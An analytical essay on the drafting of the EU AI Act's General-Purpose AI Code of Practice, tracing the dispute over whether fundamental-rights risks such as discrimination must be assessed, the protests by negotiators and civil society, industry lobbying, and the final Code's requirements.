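Some companies wanted fewer duties. The drafters' notes record complaints that there were too few qualified outside assessors and that assessors might not protect trade secrets. The notes attribute these only to "stakeholders", but the worry about trade secrets presumably came from developers. The drafters responded with a grace period until November 2025 for finding an assessor, and let companies refuse assessors who would not agree to protect confidential information. Requests like these reduce the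 work on every risk, including weapons and cyber-attacks, whereas Campos wanted companies to do more on each.

Not all of industry liked the four risks either. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, said in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that it had objected to the selected risks since the first draft. It wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the state of the technology years ahead.

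## The case against, and the protests by lawmakers and civil society

Most of the public criticism of the third draft came between its publication on 11 March 2025 and the end of that month, when the period for written comments closed. Many of the critics had taken part in the drafting or had negotiated the AI Act. They complained that the drafters had misread the Act and that the largest companies had too much influence over the text.

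### The first responses

The earliest objection came from CDT's European office in the week the draft appeared. Its programme director for equity and data, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, told Euronews that the draft confirmed "what many of us had feared", that dealing with the most serious risks to fundamental rights "would remain optional". Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* also quoted technology lobbyists who found the draft too strict. Boniface de Champris of the trade group CCIA complained of "burdensome external risk assessments" and threats to trade secrets.

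CDT published its full response on 18 March. Its main objection was to what it called a two-stage approach, in which a model had to cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk and its provider then had to find that a particular harm came specifically from the model's advanced capabilities. CDT considered the second condition unnecessary because, under recital 111, the threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A model that crosses it, in CDT's view, has already shown enough potential for harm to justify a full assessment.

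CDT wrote that, because of this condition, the draft "actively dissuades" companies from assessing fundamental rights. The concern had some basis, since a company that tested for bias and traced it to its model's advanced capabilities would have taken on new duties that it could have avoided by not testing. But CDT overstated this when it concluded that the draft had removed "all incentives" to consider such risks, since data protection law, for example, still gave companies some reason to do so.

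CDT also pointed to Article 41 of the Act, which lets the Commission write its own technical rules if harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT found it "perplexing" that this failure could disqualify a standard but not a code. Article 41 shows that lawmakers considered fundamental rights when they wrote the rules on standards. It is weaker evidence of what they meant by systemic risk, because it also covers standards for high-risk AI systems, where most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply.

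CDT also argued that the draft made the EU an outlier, since the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats privacy and environmental harm as risks of general-purpose AI. But CDT wrongly stated that the draft left out environmental risks altogether, when Appendix 1.2 listed them among the optional risks.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was more positive about the draft as a whole. Marcus, its director, said the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, the range of risks was narrower, and protections for whistleblowers seemed weaker. But she welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment, and described the draft as significant progress. She thought the Code would for now be more of a compliance tool than a way of raising safety standards. The institute still urged EU institutions to take the opportunity the Code offered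 and to be much more ambitious in later versions.

### The negotiators' letter

The dispute became political when eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Their letter became public on 25 March, and according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they had sent it at the end of the previous week.

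Seven of the eight had negotiated for the European Parliament, where a rapporteur leads the work on a law and shadow rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups or in other committees:

- Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and the Parliament's rapporteur for the Act;
- Petar Vitanov, also from the Social Democrats;
- Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, from the centre-right European People's Party;
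- Svenja Hahn, from the liberal group Renew;
- Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, from the Greens.

Clune and Vitanov had since left the Parliament. The eighth signatory, Carme Artigas, had led the talks for the Council, which represents the member states, during Spain's presidency in 2023.

The negotiators wrote that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", and that this "was never the intention" of the deal between the Parliament and the Council. De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to reinterpret and narrow a law that lawmakers had already agreed on.

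Their legal argument separates two questions: which models the Act covers, and which harms the providers of those models must then assess.

Whether a model is covered depends on its capabilities or its reach. The negotiators cited recital 111, under which a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market "due to its reach". The Annex XIII criteria for designating a model also include its number of users.

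The negotiators argued that once a model is covered, its provider must assess and mitigate all the systemic risks it may pose, including those in every area of harm named in the Act's definition, such as fundamental rights. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform's size determines whether it has extra duties. A platform that is large enough must then assess a range of risks, including those to fundamental rights, whether or not each risk is specific to large platforms. The negotiators thought that the risks of a designated model are likewise significant by their nature and need no further narrowing.

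On this view, the drafters had wrongly used high-impact capabilities, a test for deciding which models to regulate, to decide which harms to assess. The negotiators contrasted the draft's list of mandatory risks, and the criteria behind it, with the optional list in Appendix 1.2.

Finally, the negotiators cited case law of the EU's Court of Justice under which the legislature must lay down the essential rules on a matter itself and may not delegate them. If the range of risks that companies must assess is an essential rule, the drafters of a code cannot narrow it. This principle fits a voluntary code only loosely, and the drafters never claimed that the Code limited the legal duty in Article 55. The principle would apply more directly if the Commission gave the Code general validity through an implementing act. Even without such an act, a code that the Commission accepts as evidence of compliance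 can narrow a duty in practice, and this was the negotiators' real worry.

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), a commentary published three days after the letter became public, used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to show why a model's reach matters. By its makers' account, R1 used too little compute to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its many users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek would have had to assess whether R1 could help someone build a biological weapon, but it could have left out bias if it judged that bias was not specific to advanced capabilities. The draft would thus not have required DeepSeek to check for harms that spread through wide use, even though R1 would have been regulated because so many people used it.

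The weak point in the negotiators' argument is that they quoted the part of Article 3(65) that lists fundamental rights but did not discuss the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the drafters considered the core of the article's definition of systemic risk. If that phrase limits which harms count, the drafters did not confuse two questions, because the Act applies the capability test to risks as well as to models. The negotiators' best reply would be that the definition also mentions "reach", which has little to do with capability.

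The letter is still useful evidence of what some of the Act's negotiators thought they had agreed. Its signatories came from four political groups that had backed the law, so it is hard to dismiss as the view of one camp. But neither the Parliament nor the Council adopted it, only one signatory came from the Council's side, and the negotiators wrote it more than a year after the political agreement. The signatories may also remember what they intended but be wrong about what they put in the text.

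The negotiators overstated the changes in the third draft. "Suddenly" is accurate for discrimination but not for privacy, since assessing privacy risks had never been mandatory. "Entirely voluntary" is also inaccurate, because providers still had to select any other risk that met the draft's two conditions. These corrections weaken the claim of an abrupt reversal more than the legal argument, which would apply equally to the first two drafts.

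The negotiators also warned that providers of the most influential models might adopt more extreme political positions, make election manipulation or foreign interference easier, restrict access to information or contribute to discrimination. The effects, they said, could "deeply disrupt" Europe's economy and democracy. They asked Virkkunen to ensure a strong Code that covered these risks and, if necessary, to reject one that did not. This was a serious request, because the Commission would have had to turn down a Code whose drafting the AI Office had organised.

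### Civil society in the last week of March

On 24 March, the day before the negotiators' letter became public, civil society participants had their own workshop on the Code, which they had long asked for. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, later complained that the model providers had had many workshops and civil society only one, at the end, "when they told us there would only be minor changes possible". The workshop's rules barred participants from attributing remarks by name. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors reported that someone there had spoken of the need to reduce requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

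The three authors had a close view of the process. Lazaro Cabrera and David Evan Harris, of the University of California, Berkeley, belonged to the working groups. Laura Caroli had helped to write the Act as an adviser to Benifei in the Parliament. Some of the protests therefore came from people who worked together, so their agreement on what the Act means does not independently confirm that interpretation.

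Their commentary of 28 March added that lawmakers had deliberately taken recital 110 almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of commitments for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The Hiroshima text lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks that developers should watch. Caroli's involvement makes this account credible. The borrowing shows that lawmakers knew of these harms and saw them as connected to advanced models. But the Hiroshima commitment is only to "devote attention" to such risks, which is much looser than the duty in Article 55, and lawmakers put the list in a recital instead of the definition.

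Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also gave a practical reason not to leave the problem to product makers. Developers train image generators on huge collections of pictures, and researchers found child sexual abuse material in one such collection, LAION-5B. They could find it only because the dataset was open to outsiders. Most developers keep their training data private, so often only they can search it and remove such material. A company that builds an app on the finished model cannot do this, which makes the example one of the critics' best answers to the argument that harms to rights should be addressed at the level of AI systems rather than models.

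On the same day, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, published its own statement. It called the third draft "a step forward" but said it needed changes. It objected to providers alone deciding which systemic risks to assess, and called for a standardised framework. It also asked for tests of how a model affects different groups of people in real use, to complement the draft's largely technical evaluations. The draft required signatories to consult stakeholders only "where possible and relevant", and WITNESS thought this wording made consultation look unimportant.

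The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a policy research organisation that had taken part in three of the four working groups, used the strongest language. In its comments to the AI Office, it called the optional status of fundamental rights "UNACCEPTABLE" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act. It wanted the drafters to replace phrases such as "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". The definition of systemic risk and Article 55 support the critics' case better than Article 56(4) does. Under Article 56(4), the AI Office and the AI Board are to see that codes contain measures to achieve their objectives and take account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people, but the article does not specify which risks a code must cover.

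### The joint letter

By 31 March sixteen organisations and individuals had sent Virkkunen a joint letter, according to MLex's *EU's AI code doesn't protect fundamental rights, children, NGOs say* (2025). They said they were working in detail on the Code and cited the negotiators' letter as confirming their view. They asked the Commission to include fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery in the Code's list of systemic risks.

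*Civil society's urgent warning* argued that the change would turn a process of "risk investigation and discovery" into one of optional selection. Civil society groups wanted providers to test for discrimination to find out whether their models had a problem. Under the third draft, a provider would first decide whether discrimination qualified as a risk to assess, and would test for it only if the answer was yes. For many harms this is the wrong order, because nobody can tell how biased a model is, or whether its bias grows with capability, before testing it.

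Even if the drafters' definition was right and only risks specific to advanced capabilities count, a provider still needs evidence to tell which risks those are. The draft did not require providers to test their own models before ruling a risk out.

The signatories shared CDT's objection that the draft would move the burden to downstream providers. They wrote that leaving these risks off the list could even mislead providers about the harms their models might cause and their duties under the Act. A company that has assessed everything on an official list may reasonably believe that it has no other risks to assess.

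Like CDT, they complained that the draft departed from international consensus. They cited the International AI Safety Report, which lists scams, NCII, CSAM, biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms from general-purpose AI that are "already well established". The contrast is awkward for the drafters because Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired part of the Code's drafting. It is not a contradiction, because the report describes the risks of general-purpose AI, while the drafters had to decide which of them fell within a legal definition. Article 56 gives the critics better grounds for citing international work. It requires a code to take international approaches into account, but does not oblige the drafters to copy their lists of risks.

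The signatories included 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, and ARTICLE 19, CDT Europe and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which work on civil liberties. The Ada Lovelace Institute signed despite its fairly favourable response to the draft. Other signatories included the campaign network Avaaz, the European Writers' Council, and several academics, among them Harris.

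Two of the sixteen signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, are think tanks that also work on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Their support suggests that people could want weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control on the mandatory list and still think discrimination and child abuse material belonged there too. None of the signatories asked the drafters to remove any of the four listed risks.

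### Who left the drafting and who only objected

The sixteen signatories wrote that they would have the "gravest concerns" over any Code that treated these protections as optional, but they did not threaten to leave the drafting. Neither did CDT, CAIDP, WITNESS or the Ada Lovelace Institute in their statements on the third draft. The negotiators asked the Commission to reject a weak Code, but they were lawmakers and had no seat in the drafting to give up.

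One organisation, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), announced on 2 April 2025 that it was withdrawing from the discussions. It cited "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. RSF was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the Code contained no concrete provision against AI's proven dangers to access to reliable information. He added that RSF would not play the "useful idiots", as De La Feld reported.

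Bruttin's complaint was largely justified, because the third draft no longer named disinformation in its mandatory item on manipulation. That item could still have covered some organised deception, however. His complaint was also narrower than the one in the joint letter, which RSF did not sign. RSF left mainly over information and industry influence, not discrimination or privacy.

RSF withdrew three days after the deadline for written comments, when the chairs were about to prepare the final version without further public drafts. The withdrawal drew attention to RSF's complaint and did little to reduce its chance of changing the text.

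It is unclear whether any group other than RSF left or seriously considered leaving. The fullest account is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl. It reports that "some civil society organisations" walked out, naming only RSF, and that others stayed because they feared that leaving would produce a weaker Code. One representative, who asked not to be named, said that staying allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" the process, but that without civil society there was a real risk that the minimum requirements would fall further. This is evidence that some groups considered leaving, but the public record contains no threat to leave by a named group and no joint threat.

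Copyright holders came closer to rejecting the Code outright. Film producers, publishers, record companies and journalists' unions declared that "no code would be better" than the third draft (Fortune, 2025). They refused to support the text because of its copyright rules, a separate dispute from the one over fundamental rights, but did not announce that they were leaving the talks.

Before the third draft appeared, Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. These threats carried more weight than RSF's departure because a voluntary code needs companies to sign it. One civil society representative told the investigators that if the providers refused, the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". Rights groups would not be signing the Code, so a walkout could embarrass the Commission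 but could not stop the Code from working.

Critics did not organise a boycott later in the spring either. On 25 June, Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 academics and civil society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging the Commission to hold firm against industry pressure. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they warned that the major providers had sharply reduced transparency and rigorous safety testing when releasing models. WITNESS also kept working on the Code after the final version came out, and asked the Commission to involve civil society in updating it.

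### Unequal access and lobbying

On 30 April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published findings that supported RSF's charge of excessive industry influence. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations out of more than 1,000 stakeholders who had expressed interest. Nearly half of the companies reportedly invited to the model providers' workshops, 15 in all, were American. The roughly 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had also failed to share the minutes, despite promising to.

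In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office would normally take the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Many organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and they often had little time to read long drafts. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but the developers had more direct contact with the people writing the text.

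The investigators' most specific evidence comes from confidential papers they obtained, which Google and Microsoft had sent to member states about the second draft. Both companies argued, in identical wording, for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list. That change appeared in the third draft.

This shows that two of the largest providers wanted the change and coordinated their request for it, but not that they caused it. The papers went to governments, while independent chairs wrote the Code, and the drafters had their own legal reason for the shorter list. The companies also failed to get other changes they wanted, such as the removal of mandatory outside assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and much of its account comes from anonymous participants. Still, the drafters did not publicly explain in detail at the time why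 discrimination had stopped qualifying as a systemic risk between December and March, which made the lobbying explanation easier to believe.

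## What the final Code requires on fundamental rights, and what companies have done

The drafters partly addressed their critics' objections. In the final safety chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, risks to fundamental rights are one of five types of risk that a signatory must consider for every model with systemic risk. But the list of risks that every signatory must assess in full still has four entries, and none of them is discrimination, privacy or child abuse material.

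### Two ways for a risk to qualify

Measure 2.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues governs how signatories identify systemic risks. A risk can qualify through a process that each signatory runs for its own model, or because it is one of the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must treat those four as systemic for every model, whatever its own process turns up. Risks to fundamental rights depend on the process, which has three steps:

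1. Starting from the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, the signatory writes down which systemic risks its model might pose.
2. It analyses the characteristics of each risk on that list, including its nature (Appendix 1.2) and its sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. On the basis of that analysis, it decides which of the risks are systemic.

The five types in Appendix 1.1 are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They repeat the areas of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. A list of examples follows, which signatories "will draw upon" in the first step. It includes risks to non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data, freedom of expression and information, and democratic processes, as well as risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It also includes public mental health and the concentration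 of power, neither of which the third draft had named among its optional risks.

When compiling the list, signatories have to consider general information about the risks, which the drafters suggest gathering through methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, and interviews or consultations with the people affected. They also have to consider what they know about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. The last required source is relevant information that the AI Office, its scientific panel of independent experts, or another body endorsed by the AI Office has sent them or published.

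This last source gives the AI Office some influence over the outcome. The Office cannot add discrimination to the four specified risks without changing the Code, but it can send every signatory research on biased hiring, which they must then take into account.

The chapter's recital on the precautionary principle also supports the critics a little. In it, signatories recognise that they should consider current adoption rates, projected forward, when they identify risks. Adoption is the most important figure for assessing a risk that grows mainly through wide use.

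### The filter in Appendix 1.2

The second step is where a risk to rights is most likely to drop out. The drafters divided the characteristics of a systemic risk into three "essential" ones and six "contributing" ones. The essential characteristics come from Article 3(65) of the Act:

- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market;
- that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

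The contributing characteristics are that the risk increases with a model's capabilities or may emerge at their frontier, increases with the model's reach, can materialise quickly, can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, and is hard or impossible to reverse, and that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The word "essential" strongly implies that a risk lacking even one of the essential characteristics is not systemic, though the text never says so outright. The contributing characteristics have no fixed weight, and a signatory doesn't need to find a particular number of them.

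The test is harder for rights risks to meet because the Code lists a risk's increase with capability as a contributing characteristic, not an essential one. If an increase were enough to make a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, the drafters would hardly have needed to list it again among the contributing characteristics. A company can therefore argue that the essential condition requires more than an increase, for instance that the risk barely exists in weaker models. A critic could reply that the contributing characteristics are evidence for the essential ones, so a risk that grows steeply with capability should count as specific to it.

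The drafters did not settle this. In cases of doubt, signatories are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition. They also recognise that any AI Office guidance on the Act applies to the chapter, so the Office could resolve the question by publishing its view of what "specific to" means, without reopening the Code. Whether the filter should include that condition at all depends on the Act.

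### Bias as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3 refers to rights several times in its list of possible sources of systemic risk. The model propensities it lists include "discriminatory bias", which was also listed as a propensity in the third draft, and misalignment with human values, with disregard for fundamental rights as an example. Another is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to the legally protected interests of the people affected.

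The Code's list of capabilities includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This matters for the argument about specificity because it links some harms to rights to a model's capabilities, and a company that treats bias purely as an undesirable tendency has to account for that. Surveillance is a likely example, since a model that can combine text, images and records to identify and track people may threaten privacy in a way that a weaker one cannot.

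The number of business users and end-users is also a source, and it includes people who use another company's product with the model built in. In the CV-screening example, the employers who buy the software use it, but the applicants do not.

As in the third draft, though, companies do not have to assess discrimination in its own right just because it is on the list of sources.

### The CV-screening model under the final Code

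The model that gives lower scores to applicants who write in a minority dialect does not fit any of the four specified risks. People can still direct the model and shut it down, so there is no loss of control. The closest risk is harmful manipulation, which covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", but giving applicants lower scores is not an attempt to persuade anyone.

The outcome therefore depends on the process. In the first step, the provider has to draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. Recruitment is also a familiar use of language models, and there is published research on dialect prejudice. A provider would find it hard to defend leaving discrimination off its initial list, unless its model could not plausibly be used to judge people, as with a model that only generates music.

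In the second step, two of the essential characteristics look easy to establish, because recruitment software reaches employers across the EU and a flaw in the model spreads to every tool built on it. Among the contributing characteristics, the risk clearly increases with reach, but it is less clear that the risk can materialise quickly or set off a chain reaction.

The remaining question is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider would need evidence to answer it. Suppose it takes 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in dialect and has three models score them out of 100: its new model, its model from two years ago, and a small open model from another company. If all three score the dialect version about six points lower, the provider can reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That conclusion would be difficult to support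 if the gap were nine points in the new model and two in the others.

A third possible result is that the new model shows no gap on single CVs but a large one when it runs the whole recruitment process (reading applications, searching for candidates online and writing to them), because it infers people's background from cues that weaker models miss. That would be the strongest argument for calling discrimination a frontier risk, and a simple test on CVs would not reveal it.

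So a company could properly drop discrimination from its list of risks if it had compared the model with weaker ones and found that the model's bias was no worse. It might also do so if hardly anyone in the EU used the model to make decisions about people, since the impact on the market would be small.

Under the text, a company could not drop the risk merely because the General Data Protection Regulation or equality law also applies, since the absence of other laws is not one of the three essential characteristics. The drafters, however, had given the existence of other laws as a reason for leaving some risks off the mandatory list. A company also could not drop the risk because the maker of the recruitment software should deal with it, since signatories recognise that their assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the software into which others may integrate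 the model.

The Code does not require this comparison, which is a weakness. Signatories must run the model evaluations in Measure 3.2 only for risks they have already identified as systemic. Before that, they have to consider the information they have and the general information they gather. A company that had never run the test on paired CVs could rely on a literature review to conclude that bias is an old problem. In the joint letter of March 2025, organisations had objected that companies would rule out risks before investigating them. The final text reduces that problem but does not remove it.

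### If a company does identify a risk to rights

Once a signatory identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has nearly the same duties as for weapons or cyber-attacks. It must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

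A signatory must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. The final Code is stricter on this than the third draft, which made risk tiers optional for risks outside the mandatory list. Signatories must now define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. They may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four specified.

Many providers would probably use that exception for discrimination. The tiers have to be "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may also include propensities. That suits hacking, because a provider can describe what a more dangerous model would be able to do. Bias is a propensity, so a provider would find it more natural to set a maximum gap between the scores a model gives to matched applicants. The Code would allow this, but the provider would have to justify the criterion, add a safety margin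 and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. If the risk was not acceptable, the provider could not release the model until it had fixed the problem.

Another provision could work against applicants. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older reference model on a given risk, which relieves it of some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the new model to monitor that risk. The older model can be one that was on the market before July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company that had not measured bias in the older model would have no such grounds. A new model that was just as biased might then pass as similarly safe, although the company would still need benchmark results showing that it was no worse.

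### Incidents as a second route

Signatories must also report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, which the Act classes as serious incidents. They have 15 days from when they become aware of their model's involvement, and a well-founded suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough to start that period. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

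In the CV example, suppose an equality body finds that an employer discriminated against applicants, and the recruitment software company traces the scores to the model. Once the model's provider learns of this, it must report what happened, who was affected and what it intends to do. It must also consider the incident the next time it compiles its list of risks, and it may have to update its Model Report. The provider would then find it much harder to defend dropping discrimination as a risk a second time.

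This route works only if somebody notices an incident. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers, and must tell software companies and users about any direct reporting channels. But a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and so may not know there is an incident to report.

### What changed from the third draft

| Point | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
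|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same four |
| Fundamental rights in general | In an appendix for "potential consideration" | One of five types that signatories must work through |
| Discrimination, privacy, CSAM, NCII | Examples to consider "as appropriate" | Examples that signatories "will draw upon" |
| Condition for adding a risk | Foreseeable, and specific to high-impact capabilities | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with significant market impact, and able to spread at scale |
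| Reach | Not among the considerations | A contributing characteristic |
| Tiers for risks beyond the four | Optional | Required unless tiers are unsuitable |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorted behaviour, with significant large-scale harm | Distorted behaviour or beliefs, with democratic processes and fundamental rights named |
| What the Model Report covers | The risks selected | The risks identified, and how the company worked through the five types |
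| Publication | Only where necessary | Summaries, only where necessary |

The change to harmful manipulation is probably the most valuable for the critics, because companies cannot leave that risk out of their assessments. The third draft had removed the second draft's reference to democratic values. The final version covers attempts to distort people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and the drafters add that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". Every signatory must therefore assess whether its model could power a large disinformation campaign. A chatbot that gives voters wrong information by mistake would still not be covered, because this risk includes only strategic distortion.

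The Model Report is the other real gain. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, considers it the most notable of the chapter's further commitments. Signatories must describe in it how they identified risks of the five types. They do not expressly have to justify each risk they dropped, but they must keep a record of key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. The final Code therefore lets an official see how a company came to leave discrimination out of its report, whereas under the third draft the official could notice only that it was missing.

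The final Code did not restore what the protesters had lost on discrimination between the second and third drafts. Specificity is still a condition, and the provider is still the first to apply it. The rest of the system, from tests to outside evaluators, depends on the provider's decision.

### How people received the final text

The negotiators had asked Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, a Code that left these risks out. When the final version appeared, she invited every provider to sign it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Her wording could seem to support the belief that companies had shaped the text, although the stakeholders she meant presumably included civil society.

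The chairs and vice-chairs defended the chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world. In their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without naming them. The definition of systemic risk was surely one of the constraints, because much of the statement concerns it. They did not discuss fundamental rights. They worried about other gaps in the law, such as weak protection for whistleblowers, and wanted the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

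The final Code meets the joint letter's demands only in part. Fundamental rights, CSAM and NCII are now all in the appendix that signatories have to work through, but none is among the four specified risks. The negotiators had wanted providers to assess every area of harm in the Act's definition. The five types of risk cover those areas at the first step of the process, but the second step applies the filter they had objected to.

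Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made the opposite complaint, saying that the Code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The negotiators had complained that the draft fell short of the Act. Both complaints can be true, so together they don't show that the drafters found the right middle. A code can, for example, demand more than the law does about outside testing and less about which risks a company has to test for.

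### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies whose models the chairs gave as examples of the frontier, as well as much smaller firms such as Almawave, Dweve and Pleias.

Fewer companies are applying the rules on systemic risk than the number of signatories suggests. The chairs expected those rules to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. According to the European Commission, a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may sign the chapter voluntarily, but must then specify which of its models it will apply the measures to.

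xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and signed only the safety chapter, announced its decision in July 2025, before the duties took effect. "xAI supports AI safety," the company said in the statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Since it signed that chapter, xAI is bound by Measure 2.1 and has to draw on NCII, CSAM and hateful content when it compiles its list of risks.

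Meta refused to sign the Code, so it cannot cite the filter in Appendix 1.2 as an agreed method for leaving out discrimination. If one of its models has systemic risk, Meta must assess whatever the Act's definition covers and explain its approach to the AI Office. If that definition includes discrimination, Meta's refusal will have left it with a broader duty than the one its competitors have been checking their compliance against.

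### What company documents can and cannot reveal

According to the joint letter, only one of nine company safety frameworks seriously addressed human rights. This is a useful baseline, but campaigners did the count, and the companies wrote the frameworks before anyone required them to consider rights.

A more systematic comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared the day after the final Code. It collects passages from companies' public documents that correspond to each measure in the third draft's safety commitments. This is a good way to find out whether companies already write risk tiers or use outside evaluators. It is less informative about rights, because a passage about biological weapons can match a measure on risk tiers as well as a passage about discrimination can.

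Companies have also described their own compliance. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such accounts are useful, but they come from the companies whose compliance is in question.

The full Model Reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI would settle whether each company treats any risk to rights as systemic. As under the third draft, the AI Office receives these reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories do not have to show them to anyone else, and Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep them confidential.

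The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results. If it covers only the four specified risks, the company has probably identified no others, but readers would not know whether it had tested for discrimination and found nothing specific to its model, or had dismissed the risk after a brief discussion.

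A bias test in a company's public documentation also doesn't show that the company treats discrimination as a systemic risk. Developers have a commercial reason to check for bias, because customers don't want a biased product. Such a test does not bind the company, as the Code does for systemic risks, to stay below a set threshold, let outsiders check the result, or hold back a model that fails. Whether a company has tested for a harm, whether it has identified that harm as systemic, and whether it has set a limit are therefore separate questions.

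Companies have an incentive to keep their lists of risks short. Each additional risk requires new tests, scenarios, acceptance criteria and regular updates, and adds one more reason the company might have to delay a release. Leaving a risk out has few consequences for the company unless the AI Office challenges the decision. Few signatories are likely to add a fifth risk voluntarily, though their confidential reports might show otherwise.

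### What the AI Office has asked since August 2026

For the first year, supervision was largely cooperative. Signatories had set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered model safety, systemic risk management and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

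The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is likely to be right, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

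The requests fell into two groups. The first covered safety and security, independent external evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

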